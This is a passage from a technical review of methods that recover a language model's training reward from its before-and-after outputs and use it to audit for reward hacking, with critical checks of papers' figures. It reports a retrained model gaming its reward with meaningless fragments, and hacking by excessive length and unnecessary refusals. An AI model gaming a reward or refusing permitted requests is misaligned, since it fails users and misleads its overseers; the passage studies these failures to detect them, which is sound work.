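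Entropy measures the difference. A 50% prediction has an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. In the coin-toss case, each reward's prediction also has an entropy of 0.69, so all the uncertainty comes from noise. In the second case, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.20, and the remaining 0.49 comes from disagreement among the rewards. Uncertainty from noise is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from disagreement is called epistemic.

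In the Llama-3.2-1B experiment, the median entropy for pairs fell from about 0.2 in the first round to near zero by the third. For single texts, it fell only from about 0.64 to 0.57. Disagreement among the rewards was low for single texts, so the team attributes most of the remaining uncertainty to texts near the boundary between toxic and non-toxic.

### What the recovered rewards could do

The main experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, SmolLM models with 135 million and 360 million, and Llama-3.2-1B. An appendix adds Llama-3.1-8B. The team trained each model using PPO with a KL penalty and a RoBERTa toxicity classifier as the reward. Before and after this training, each model continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts by about 20 tokens. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, between 12% and 26% of the continuations were toxic before training. By the end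 of training, the figure was 2% or less for most models.

A second task used Anthropic's helpfulness data and an existing GPT-2-based reward model as the training reward. The results for the two Llama models were:

| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.832 | 0.916 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
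| F1 on single texts | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| Calibration error on pairs | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen non-toxic (or helpful) text scores higher than a randomly chosen toxic (or unhelpful) one. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies.

For toxicity, *The Alignment Auditor* also reports an effect size, the distance between the average scores of toxic and non-toxic texts divided by their typical spread. It was 1.325 for the 1B model and 1.821 for the 8B model. The two groups overlap a good deal, though the paper describes the separation as clear. If the groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, the best possible threshold misclassifies about 25% of texts for the 1B model and 18% for the 8B model.

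The larger model therefore gives a better toxicity score but not a better helpfulness score. Its calibration on pairs is slightly worse in both tasks, which contradicts the team's claim that calibration improves with size.

Part of the trouble with helpfulness may be that the score $R_\theta(o)$ depends only on the response, not on the prompt. We can often recognise an insult without knowing what came before it, but we can't tell whether a recipe is helpful without knowing what the user asked for. Without the prompt, the score can reward a helpful tone or a typical length, but not whether the response answers the question.

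An accuracy of 0.752 on toxicity pairs is hard to judge without knowing the best accuracy any classifier could reach, which the team could have calculated from the log-ratios of the two models' probabilities. The figure does suggest that the reward captures more than whether a text is toxic. If the before model's continuations are toxic 26% of the time and the after model's 2%, a reward based on that distinction alone, with ties broken at random, would identify the after model's text in only about 62% of pairs. Finer degrees of toxicity, or a change of style that came with the training, could explain the higher accuracy.

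The pairwise calibration figures are inconsistent with the reported accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. When a reward ranks the wrong text first, it gives the right one a probability below 0.5, so the squared error for that pair is at least 0.25. The 1B toxicity reward misorders 24.8% of pairs, so its Brier score should be at least 0.062, but the reported score is 0.053. The other three columns have the same inconsistency. The team rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration, so the accuracy and the Brier score may come from different predictions. If every pair in that step lists the after model's text first, the rescaling can add a constant that favours that text, making the reward look well calibrated without ranking the texts any more accurately.

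### One round or five

The team's main evidence that the rounds reduce ambiguity is a comparison on Llama-3.2-1B:

| | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Epistemic uncertainty, single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |

*The Alignment Auditor* concludes that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability" even where accuracy doesn't distinguish the methods. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or in five, because the likelihoods multiply to the same product either way. If both conditions used the same pairs, the gap between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation or from the extra optimisation, since five rounds take 15,000 steps and one round takes 3,000. If the single round used only a fifth of the pairs,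 the gap shows the effect of having five times as much data, not of dividing it into rounds.

The appendix doesn't state how many pairs the single round used, but the numbers fit quite well with a difference in the amount of data. Llama-3.2-1B represents a token with 2,048 numbers, so a log-determinant of −196 means an average of about −0.1 per weight. If the prior variance was 1, the precision of a typical weight (one divided by its variance) rose from 1 to about 1.10. Five times the data would raise it to 1.50, which gives a log-determinant of about −830, close to the reported −897. Too few optimisation steps are a less plausible explanation, because 3,000 steps at the stated learning rate should be ample for such small changes. The accuracy on pairs doesn't fit, though. The team reports that it increased from round to round, but the single-round condition has the higher accuracy, so that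 condition can't simply be the first round of the same run.

By the same arithmetic, the typical weight still has a standard deviation of about 0.80 after all five rounds, down from 1 in the prior. A few combinations of features may be well determined, but most individual weights are nearly as uncertain as they were at the start.

The number of features also affects the comparison between model sizes. The log-determinant is a sum over all features, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them. The 8B model has a lower log-determinant than the 1B model, which the team reads as a sign that larger models have more identifiable rewards. But the average per weight is −0.31 for the 8B model and −0.44 for the 1B model, so the typical weight is less certain in the larger one.

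### Contraction without agreement

How the posterior narrows follows from the approximation itself. At the optimum, the new variance of weight $j$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2} = \frac{1}{s_j^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,\big(\Delta\phi_{ij}\big)^2.$$

Here $s_j^2$ is the variance before the round, $p_i$ is the predicted probability that $o^+$ in pair $i$ is the preferred text, and $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ is the difference between the two texts on feature $j$. No term in the sum can be negative, so every new pair either narrows the posterior or leaves its width unchanged.

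The formula contains the predictions but not the labels. If the labels were shuffled, so that the "after" text in each pair came from either model at random, the best prediction would be close to 50% for every pair. Because $p(1-p)$ is largest at 50%, the posterior would narrow even faster than with real labels, although the data would contain no information about any reward. An auditor can therefore infer from a low log-determinant that the method has processed many comparisons with varied features, but not that those comparisons agree.

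The team proposes treating a posterior that widens between rounds as a warning of conflicting evidence or a misspecified reward. But the posterior can't widen at the optimum, so a widening would show only that the optimiser had not finished.

Treating the weights as independent also hides ambiguity. Suppose two features are identical in every text. The data can then determine the sum of their weights but not the individual weights, which is the simplest form of non-identifiability. With a prior variance of 1 and enough data to add 99 to the precision of each weight, the approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, and their difference a standard deviation of 0.14. In the exact posterior, the standard deviation of the difference is still 1.41, the same as in the prior. The internal features of language models are rarely identical but often strongly correlated, so the method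 is probably most overconfident about how weight is divided among correlated features.

The posterior covers only rewards of the assumed linear form, even if it is exact and very narrow. If the training reward penalised insults except when the writer was quoting someone, a linear score over averaged features might not express the exception well. With enough data, the weights would converge to the best linear approximation, and the posterior would become narrow around a wrong reward. *The Alignment Auditor* acknowledges that the linear form is restrictive for complex behaviour and that weak features can hide the structure of the task. It proposes richer, non-linear rewards for later work, which would probably widen the posterior.

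### Uncertainty as a warning

An auditor could also use the posterior to find texts on which the recovered reward is unreliable. The team measured how much each text's score varied across the rewards in the posterior. This variation had a correlation of 0.989 with the text's Mahalanobis distance, which is how far its features lie from those of the training texts after allowing for their usual spread and correlations.

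Much of this agreement is built in. In a linear model with independent Gaussian weights, the variance of a text's score is

$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\phi_j(o)^2.$$

The team standardised the features on the training texts, so $\phi_j(o)$ is zero for an average text. Doubling every feature's distance from the average quadruples the variance and doubles the Mahalanobis distance, whatever the weights are. The two measures give features different importance, so the correlation needn't be perfect, but the prior alone would also produce a strong one. Computing the correlation under the prior would show how much of the 0.989 is due to learning from the pairs.

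A test with irrelevant keywords has a similar gap. The team inserted marker words into some of the texts and tried to detect them with three signals. The RoBERTa classifier's toxicity probability did little better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.58. The average recovered reward reached 0.63 to 0.71, and the variance of the reward 0.86 to 0.88. A toxicity classifier should ignore irrelevant words, so its low score is the desired result. The test lacks a natural baseline, the distance from the training texts, which can be computed without a reward. Given the correlation of 0.989, this distance would probably detect the markers about as well.

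Detecting unfamiliar text is still useful, because a recovered reward is unreliable on such text. A shortcut present throughout the training pairs is a harder problem. If the after model always wrote shorter sentences, for example, the method would have plenty of evidence about that feature and would assign it low variance, even if the training reward did not depend on sentence length.

### Retraining with each round's reward

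In the last stage of the audit, the team trained the before model with PPO again, using the posterior average as the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's result about the average supports this choice, since averaging a linear score over the posterior gives the same value as computing the score with the average weights.

The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without having the quality the reward was meant to measure. Llama-3.2-1B stopped producing toxic text largely because it stopped writing sentences and produced short fragments instead, such as "Edit. And" and "Mcument?)". Training was unstable, and final toxicity was worse than with later rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the printed continuations were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original reward. The curves for average reward and KL divergence also followed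 the original run closely. The team repeated the toxicity comparison over five runs.

This is stronger evidence than the group's first retraining test, which compared only toxicity and gave mixed results on the 410M model. The failure in round one is also informative, because an auditor who checked only the reward's accuracy would have missed the flaw. The first-round reward could separate texts that the two models had already written, and the flaw appeared only when PPO searched for text that scored even higher.

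The team credits the improvement to the narrower posterior. But PPO used only the average weights, so the width of the posterior had no direct effect on training. The second-round average uses twice as many pairs as the first, so it may be a better estimate. An ordinary logistic regression on all the pairs would produce similar weights without a posterior. If retraining on those weights worked equally well, the extra data would explain the improvement. The uncertainty could affect training if PPO subtracted a penalty for high variance, which would discourage the model from drifting into unfamiliar text such as "Mcument?)".

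### Training harder on the difficult pairs

The group's other method from October 2025, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that a reward model learns little from easy pairs. If the before model writes an obscene rant and the after model writes a polite sentence, almost any sensible reward orders them correctly. The method therefore gives extra weight to "failures", which are pairs that the reward model orders wrongly or scores nearly equally.

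At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of pairs and computes $\Delta$ for each pair, the score of the after model's text minus the score of the before model's text. Every pair with $\Delta$ below a threshold counts as a failure. In a variant that uses toxicity labels, a pair also counts as a failure if either text's score contradicts its label. The variant without labels starts by treating the worst 20% of pairs as failures and reduces this share to zero over 100 rounds.

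A second scoring head, with its own weights $w_F$, corrects the main score on these pairs. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{fail}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w_F \rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises large corrections. The factor $\lambda$ starts at 10 and decays, so the difficult pairs dominate early and have less influence later.

The base loss comes in two versions, which also serve as the baselines when used without the extra terms. Maximum margin asks the after model's text to lead by 0.8 points, and failures have to lead by more. Maximum entropy uses the logistic loss

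$$\ell_\tau(\Delta) = \log\big(1 + e^{-\Delta/\tau}\big)$$

with a temperature $\tau$ of 1, and a lower temperature for failures. A pair in the wrong order by one point costs 1.31 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it costs 2.13.

The team trained Pythia-410M, two SmolLM2 models and a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model to avoid toxic text, again with a RoBERTa toxicity classifier as the reward. For each model, it generated 20,000 pairs from highly toxic prompts. The recovered reward was a small neural network that took sentence embeddings from a separate model as input, so the method needs only the texts, not access to the audited model's internals.

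The study also compares the recovered scores with the training reward directly. Its measure is STARC, a distance between rewards that ignores differences of scale and zero point. It subtracts the mean from each set of scores, divides by the sum of their absolute values and adds up the remaining differences. Identical rewards have a distance of 0 and exactly opposite ones a distance of 2. For bell-shaped scores, unrelated rewards come out at about 1.41. On Pythia-410M the results were:

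| Method | F1 | AUROC | STARC distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware margin, with labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware entropy, with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware margin, no labels | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware entropy, no labels | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

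The versions without labels classify best but are furthest from the training reward. The team claims that the version without labels has the lowest distance and reduces the error by up to 24%, but in the table its distance is 16% higher than the baseline's with maximum entropy and 24% higher with maximum margin. Only the versions with labels are closer to the training reward than the baseline, by 11% at best. If the scores followed a bell curve, the distances would correspond to correlations with the training reward of about 0.80 for the best version with labels, 0.75 for its baseline and 0.66 for the version without labels.

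The versions without labels matter most in practice, because an auditor of an unknown reward has no labels. In these versions, accuracy rose but the scores came no closer to the training reward, as in the group's first study. This is probably because pushing difficult pairs apart makes a graded score more like a yes-or-no verdict. That helps to sort texts into two groups but destroys the finer order within each.

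The failure-aware method without labels correctly classified 82.5% of 10,000 human-labelled Jigsaw comments, compared with 77.0% for standard maximum entropy. It was right on 1,001 comments that maximum entropy got wrong, and the reverse was true of 457. This again measures only how well the rewards detect toxicity.

In the retraining test, about 6% of SmolLM2-360M's outputs were toxic after training on a failure-aware reward, compared with 9% for a standard recovered reward and 4% for the original.

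### Whether difficult pairs carry information or noise

The team offers a proof that learning from failures reduces non-identifiability. Requiring a larger lead on some pairs rules out some of the rewards that met the old requirement, which shrinks the set of admissible rewards. But any stricter requirement would do the same, including one based on a wrong label.

The shrinkage also doesn't affect how the rewards rank texts. If a reward leads by at least 0.8 points on every pair, and failures now need a lead of 1.6, doubling all its scores meets the new requirement without changing any ranking. Every ranking that was possible before is therefore still possible, and only the scale, which was arbitrary, has changed.

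The argument for the maximum-entropy version is that the loss on failures is higher than before, so fewer rewards stay below any given loss. Doubling the loss on every pair would have the same effect without adding information. The proof for the lower temperature is also flawed, because it assumes that lowering the temperature always raises the loss. The loss falls when a reward ranks a pair correctly by a small margin. For a margin of 0.1, it drops from 0.64 at a temperature of 1 to 0.60 at 0.5.

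Whether the extra weight helps in practice depends on why a pair is difficult. The reward model may have missed something real, such as a veiled threat with no obscene words, and giving that pair more weight can correct the mistake. But a pair can also be in the "wrong" order by chance, when each model happens to produce what the other usually would.

The three-response example from the log-ratio formula shows how this can go wrong. For a pair with responses 1 and 3, the after model wrote response 3 with relative weight 0.30 and response 1 with relative weight 0.04, so the logistic loss put response 3 ahead by 2.015 points. Adding a failure loss of the same form with $\lambda = 10$ makes each pair in the wrong order count 11 times, which raises the weight of 0.04 to 0.44, above 0.30. The loss then pulls the two scores together. If response 3 fell behind, the more common pairs would become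 the failures and push it back up, so the scores settle at a tie. The method erases a real preference because it gives chance exceptions too much weight. In this example, that happens whenever $\lambda$ is above 6.5.

The decay of $\lambda$ limits the damage, because the ordinary loss can restore the difference once the extra weight is gone. The loss may not restore it fully if the network has already memorised accidental features of the exceptions. The team also notes that the method may treat a small margin as an error when it reflects real ambiguity in a preference.

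In one experiment, the team kept the number of pairs constant and varied the share that matched a toxic text from the before model with a non-toxic text from the after model. When such pairs were scarce and most pairs contained two non-toxic texts, every method recovered the training reward less well, and the failure-aware versions did about as well as the baselines or slightly worse. As the share grew, the failure-aware versions improved fastest. Difficult pairs thus helped when the data contained enough real differences to learn the reward from. The team could control the share only because it knew what the model had been trained to do.

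The Bayesian method's split of uncertainty is meant to distinguish a missed signal from a chance exception, which the score gap that defines a failure cannot do. If the rewards in the posterior give a pair different probabilities, more training on it could resolve the difference. If they all give it a probability near 50%, it is probably noise. An auditor who can query both models can also sample each difficult prompt again, perhaps 20 times per model. If the before model keeps producing a veiled threat and the after model never does, that is evidence about the reward, but an exception that doesn't recur deserves no extra weight.

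## February 2026: contrastive recovery and the search for reward hacking

The Imperial College London group had worked mostly on toxicity, which is easy to recognise without knowing the reward. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to recover five different reward models from a 7-billion-parameter language model. They also wanted to use the recovered reward to find reward hacking in a finished model and repair it.

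### Picking one response out of five

For each prompt, the team samples one response from the after model and $K$ responses from the before model. They use $K = 4$ by default. A scoring network $R$ gives each of the $K + 1$ candidates a score, and the scores determine how likely each candidate is to be the after model's:

$$P(i \mid \text{candidates}) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

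Training minimises $-\log P$ for the candidate that came from the after model, a loss known as InfoNCE. A network that scores all five candidates equally assigns each a probability of 20% and has a loss of 1.61. The team calls the method contrastive inverse reinforcement learning.

The formula doesn't contain the two models' probabilities or $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute, because these terms cancel. The proof, in an appendix, assumes that the after model is optimal, so that $\pi_{\text{after}} = \pi_{\text{before}}\, e^{R} / Z$, and that its response is equally likely to be at any position in the candidate set.

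1. Suppose that candidate $i$ came from the after model. The probability of drawing the whole set is then $\pi_{\text{after}}(y_i)$ times the before-probabilities of all the other candidates.
2. Replace $\pi_{\text{after}}(y_i)$ with $\pi_{\text{before}}(y_i)\, e^{R(x,y_i)} / Z(x)$. The product now contains the before-probability of every candidate, including $i$.
3. That product, divided by $Z(x)$, is the same whichever candidate came from the after model. Only $e^{R(x,y_i)}$ depends on $i$.
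4. Bayes' theorem divides this expression by its sum over all candidates. The common factor cancels and leaves the formula above.

The three-response example from the log-ratio formula confirms this. In a set with $K = 2$ that contains each response once, the case in which the after model wrote response 3 has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.090. The weights for responses 2 and 1 are 0.020 and 0.012. The probability that the after model wrote response 3 is therefore 0.090 / 0.122, or 74%. The ratios of after-probability to before-probability for responses 3, 2 and 1 were 3, 0.667 and 0.4, which sum to 4.067, and 3 / 4.067 is also 74%.

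The best possible score is thus the log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt. With $K = 1$, the method is the two-sample classifier described earlier. A larger $K$ doesn't change what the network should learn, but it may help the network learn from limited data.

Beigi and colleagues first write the optimal policy with $R/\beta$ in the exponent, but leave $\beta$ out of their next equation and the proof. The network therefore learns the training reward divided by $\beta$. They conclude in the appendix that differences in reward are "uniquely identified", but this is true only of the rescaled differences.

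### What a separate network adds

Like the two-sample classifier, the separate network needs only text from the two models, not their probabilities. Its score also comes from a single network with a simple last layer, so the score can be broken into parts. The network may also work better on reworded text, since Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models ranked paraphrases far more reliably than log-ratios did.

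The network may learn any difference between the two sources, even an irrelevant one. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) derives the same log-ratio reward for flow matching, a technique for training generative models. It warns that a classifier may separate the sources by irrelevant artifacts, so it restricts the classifier to the features of a pretrained network. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the practitioner chooses which features a classifier uses to compare expert demonstrations with a model's responses. Both works use the score to train a better model, so they can safely exclude features that don't matter to the user. But an auditor who excludes features in advance may miss a flaw in the training reward that depends on them.

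Recovering the reward is also harder when the two models are easy to tell apart. If the after model's response leads a rival by 10 points, the formula predicts about one error in 22,000 comparisons. A sample of 50,000 prompts would contain only a few such errors, and almost certainly none at a lead of 20 points. The network can learn from these data that the after model wrote the text, but the data provide little evidence of how large the lead should be. The network has to infer the order of the highest-scoring responses from features they share with less clear cases. Beigi and colleagues don't report how often their network picked the right candidate, which would have shown how serious this problem was.

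### Agreement with five known rewards

The before model in the main experiments was a supervised version of Llama-2-7B. The team trained it separately against five existing reward models, then tried to recover each reward from 50,000 contrastive pairs using a scoring network with 98 million parameters. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

| Training reward | Spearman | Pearson | Pairs in the same order | Agreement on the top 10% |
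|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 0.91 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The Spearman correlation compares rankings, and the Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. Both are 1 for perfect agreement. The Pearson values are higher than the roughly 0.80 implied by the best result of failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, a result that required toxicity labels.

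The paper's introduction claims a correlation of at least 0.89 "across all configurations", but only one of the five Spearman values reaches that figure, and two of the Pearson values are below it. The 0.89 in the abstract is close to the average Pearson correlation.

A more important problem is that the paper doesn't describe the responses used to compute these correlations. If half came from each model, part of the correlation would only reflect telling the two models apart. In a later comparison, the training reward averages 2.15 for the before model's responses and 4.55 for the after model's. If the rewards within each group had a standard deviation of 1 point, a score based only on which model wrote the text would have a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the training reward. An auditor wants to know how well the recovered reward orders several responses from the same model to the same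 prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt would also avoid the constants that the method leaves undetermined.

Beigi and colleagues emphasize the last column because hacking occurs among the highest-scoring responses. They define it as the overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.91, the overlap would be about 70%, but the table reports 93.2%. The recovered reward might be more accurate at the top of the ranking. Or the column might count responses that both rewards place outside the top tenth, as well as those both place inside it. Two unrelated rewards would then agree on 82% of responses, and the table's figures would be much less impressive.

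The team also varied the number of before responses, the amount of data and the network size. The results at the default settings match the Ultra-RM row, so these tests appear to use the reward that was easiest to recover.

| Before responses per set ($K$) | Spearman | Pairs of data | Spearman | Network parameters | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 5,000 | 0.79 | 24 million | 0.78 |
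| 2 | 0.87 | 10,000 | 0.84 | 46 million | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 25,000 | 0.87 | 98 million | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 50,000 | 0.89 | 210 million | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 100,000 | 0.89 | | |

Using four before responses instead of one raises the correlation only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.89, and makes training take 3.7 times as long. Some of this gain may come from the additional text, because a set with $K = 4$ contains five responses and a set with $K = 1$ contains two. The amount of data and the size of the network matter more, up to about 50,000 pairs and 100 million parameters. Results were almost the same when the team replaced Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B.

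The paper's text doesn't always match its tables here either. The text gives the improvement in pairwise accuracy from $K = 4$ to $K = 16$ as 2.4%, but the table lists 87.8% and 88.2%, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. The text also describes the variance of the training gradients as falling as $K$ increases, but in the table it triples.

The team had both language models, so it could have computed their exact log-ratios and correlated them with the training reward, but this useful comparison is missing. A higher correlation than the network's would mean that the network lost information when it learned from samples, while a lower one would suggest that the network had smoothed out accidental effects of the training run.

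### Copying the after model

For the retraining test, Beigi and colleagues trained the before model with PPO on each recovered reward, then used GPT-4 to compare each new model's responses with the after model's. The new models won between 45.8% and 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean GPT-4 had no preference. Beigi and colleagues write in the introduction that all win rates are within 2% of 50%, but the rates for RM-Safe (47.8%) and ArmoRM-8B (45.8%) fall outside that range.

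The team compared the method with two ways of copying the after model without a separate reward. Imitation learning trains the before model on the after model's responses. DPO treats the after model's responses as preferred and the before model's responses as rejected.

| Model | KL divergence from the after model | Average training reward | Win rate against the after model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before model | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
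| Imitation learning | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| After model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

DPO does slightly better on every measure. The researchers expected this because DPO skips fitting a reward network. They argue that the network is worth the slightly worse results because its components can be examined. They did not check whether the DPO-trained model's log-ratio also agreed with the training reward better than the contrastive network did. If it did, an auditor who only wanted scores would have no reason to use the contrastive network.

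The recovered reward achieves 94% of the original increase in reward, from 2.15 to 4.41 out of a possible 4.55. The paper's text gives 96% to 99% across the five reward models.

The missing $\beta$ should have skewed this test, because Beigi and colleagues retrained with "identical PPO hyperparameters" but the recovered reward is the training reward divided by $\beta$. If the original run used a $\beta$ of 0.1, the recovered reward is ten times too large for the same KL penalty. In the three-response example, the best policy would then give response 3 almost every time, while the after model gives it 60% of the time. Retraining needs a KL weight of 1 to match the after model.

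The settings for the team's later repairs suggest a possible explanation for the close match. Those runs start with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and adjust it to keep the divergence near a target. If the retraining test did the same, the adjustment would have corrected the scale. The target would also have set in advance how far the new model moved from the before model, so the match would be evidence only about the direction of the change.

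### The KL figures

A KL divergence of 0.0458 between the before and after models is too small to fit the rest of the table if it refers to whole responses. By Pinsker's inequality, two models this close can't differ by more than about 0.15 in the probability they assign to any event. The before model would then win at least about 35% of comparisons with the after model, but it wins only 18.2%.

The paper doesn't give a unit for the divergence figure, but it could be an average per token. If so, for responses of 200 tokens, the before model's divergence would be about 9 per response and the retrained model's about 5. The retrained model would then have covered only about half the distance to the after model, even though GPT-4 rates the two models' responses almost equally. These results don't conflict, because GPT-4 may rate two dissimilar texts as equally good. But the recovered reward would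 reproduce the after model's behaviour less closely than the win rates suggest.

The imitation learning result remains odd on either reading. The average reward covers 68% of the gap, but the divergence barely changes, even though training on the after model's text should bring the two models closer together.

Several other KL figures seem to have misplaced decimal points, making them ten times too large. The table for data size gives 0.038 for 10,000 pairs, 0.26 for 25,000 and 0.021 for 50,000. The table for network size gives 0.21 for the default network, which has a divergence of 0.021 elsewhere. After correction, the smallest network leads to a divergence of 0.052 and the smallest dataset to 0.058, both higher than the before model's 0.0458. If all the tables use the same measure, retraining on a reward with a correlation of almost 0.8 surprisingly left the language model further from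 the after model than it would have been without retraining.

The margins of error add to the doubt, because the divergence for RM-HH is 0.025 ± 0.03, a range that includes both zero and the before model's distance. The margins may also contain misplaced decimals. The paper links to no code and doesn't give the original run's $\beta$ or the length of the responses, so an independent team would have to guess settings that affect these figures.

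### A scorecard for the reward

Beigi and colleagues next use a sparse autoencoder to split activations from the last hidden layer of the recovered reward network into features. Marks and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, but on activations from the RLHF-tuned model.

The choice of layer matters because the reward is a weighted sum of that layer's activations $h$:

$$R = w \cdot h + b.$$

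The autoencoder approximates $h$ as a sum of directions $d_i$, each multiplied by the activation $f_i$ of its feature. Substituting this sum into the formula splits the reward in the same way:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c, \qquad \omega_i = w \cdot d_i.$$

Each feature has a fixed weight $\omega_i$, so its contribution to the reward depends only on how active it is. In an invented example, a response activates "answers directly" at 2.0 and "restates the question" at 1.8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, these features contribute 1.6 and 0.9, so the response scores 2.5 plus the constant. The auditor can then ask whether restating the question should earn 0.9 points.

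The contributions add up exactly to $\hat{R}$, the reward computed from the approximation. $\hat{R}$ may differ from the recovered reward $R$, so the team trains the autoencoder with a second loss that penalises errors in the reward. The paper doesn't report how large the remaining errors are, how many features the autoencoder has or how many can be active at once.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* gives reason to want those numbers. This earlier study decomposed an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and found features with a large effect on the reward. Removing a feature for the phrase "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. Removing the four features responsible lowered the score again, but often not to its original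 level, so the features explained only part of the reward. The autoencoders also worked worst on the later layers, and Beigi and colleagues use the last hidden layer. On the other hand, the study suggested training the autoencoder to preserve reward differences, which is close to what Beigi and colleagues' second loss does.

A commenter on the study asked whether someone could find the same flaws by reading high-scoring responses and editing them to see what changed the score. Another commenter counted strings in the training data. In 940 pairs, only the rejected response contained a web address beginning with "https://", while in 199 pairs only the preferred response did, which largely explains why the reward model disliked web addresses. An auditor with text from the model before and after tuning can make similar counts without a reward network or an autoencoder. Beigi and colleagues don't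 include such a baseline.

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) also applies sparse autoencoders directly to a reward model, one that scores the steps of mathematical reasoning, and uses the features to correct scores for logically wrong solutions. These features come from the reward that the developer uses, whereas a feature of a recovered reward may instead reflect how the new network distinguishes two models.

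### Flagging the features behind known hacks

To decide which features represent hacking, Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 responses that earn a high training reward but behave badly. For each feature they compute the average contribution $\bar{H}_i$ on these examples, then compare it with the average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the same contribution on ordinary text:

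$$H_i = \frac{\bar{H}_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The method flags a feature if $\bar{H}_i$ is positive and $H_i$ is above 2. Suppose a "restates the question" feature usually contributes 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but averages 0.9 on the hacked examples. Its $H_i$ is 2.7, so the method flags it. A helpfulness feature might contribute more on the hacked examples, say 1.8, but if it usually averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its $H_i$ is only 0.6 and the method doesn't flag it.

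The team checked the threshold with a permutation test, which repeats the calculation on random samples of ordinary text. This guards against flagging features by chance, but the hacked examples may also differ from ordinary text in ways unrelated to hacking. For example, if most of the unnecessary refusals are responses to chemistry questions, a chemistry feature could be flagged too. Comparing the hacked responses with good responses to the same prompts would remove this problem.

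The rule can also find only features that raise the reward. Activations in this autoencoder are never negative, so a feature with a negative weight can't contribute positively. Beigi and colleagues treat features that lower the reward on hacked examples as legitimate. But a reward can penalise the wrong things, as with the web addresses, and the rule would never flag such a penalty.

The study used three kinds of reward hacking. One was synthetic, with a flawed reward and a second reward treated as the true one. The others were excessive length and unnecessary refusal. The method flagged 22 features for length and 19 for refusal. GPT-4o described each feature from the passages that activated it most, and the team grouped similar descriptions. The four groups of length features were elaboration, restatement, caveats and padding with lists. The refusal features were refusal templates, hedging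 and phrases about safety.

The labelled examples already direct the search towards these patterns, although the paper says the method finds them "without being told what to look for". GPT-4o also received only passages from the hacked examples, so its description was likely to mention verbosity whenever those examples had been selected for being too long.

The team then used the total contribution of the flagged features to separate hacked from normal responses.

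| Type of hacking | AUROC, training reward | AUROC, simple heuristic | AUROC, flagged features | AUPRC, flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The flagged features do better than both alternatives, but they have the advantage of labelled hacks. An ordinary classifier trained on the same 100 to 500 examples would be a fairer comparison. If it did as well, detection would not need the recovered reward.

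The abstract claims that the method identifies hacking features with over 90% precision, and the introduction makes the same claim about hacked outputs. No table reports precision for either. AUROC does not measure precision, and AUPRC, which averages precision over the possible detection thresholds, is at most 0.84. A strict threshold might reach 90% precision while missing many hacks, but the paper gives no such threshold.

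Precision also depends on how common hacking is. If the scores for hacked and normal responses follow bell curves with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 can catch 83% of hacked responses while wrongly flagging 17% of normal ones. At that threshold, its precision is 83% when half the responses are hacked, but 35% when only one in ten is.

### Four repairs

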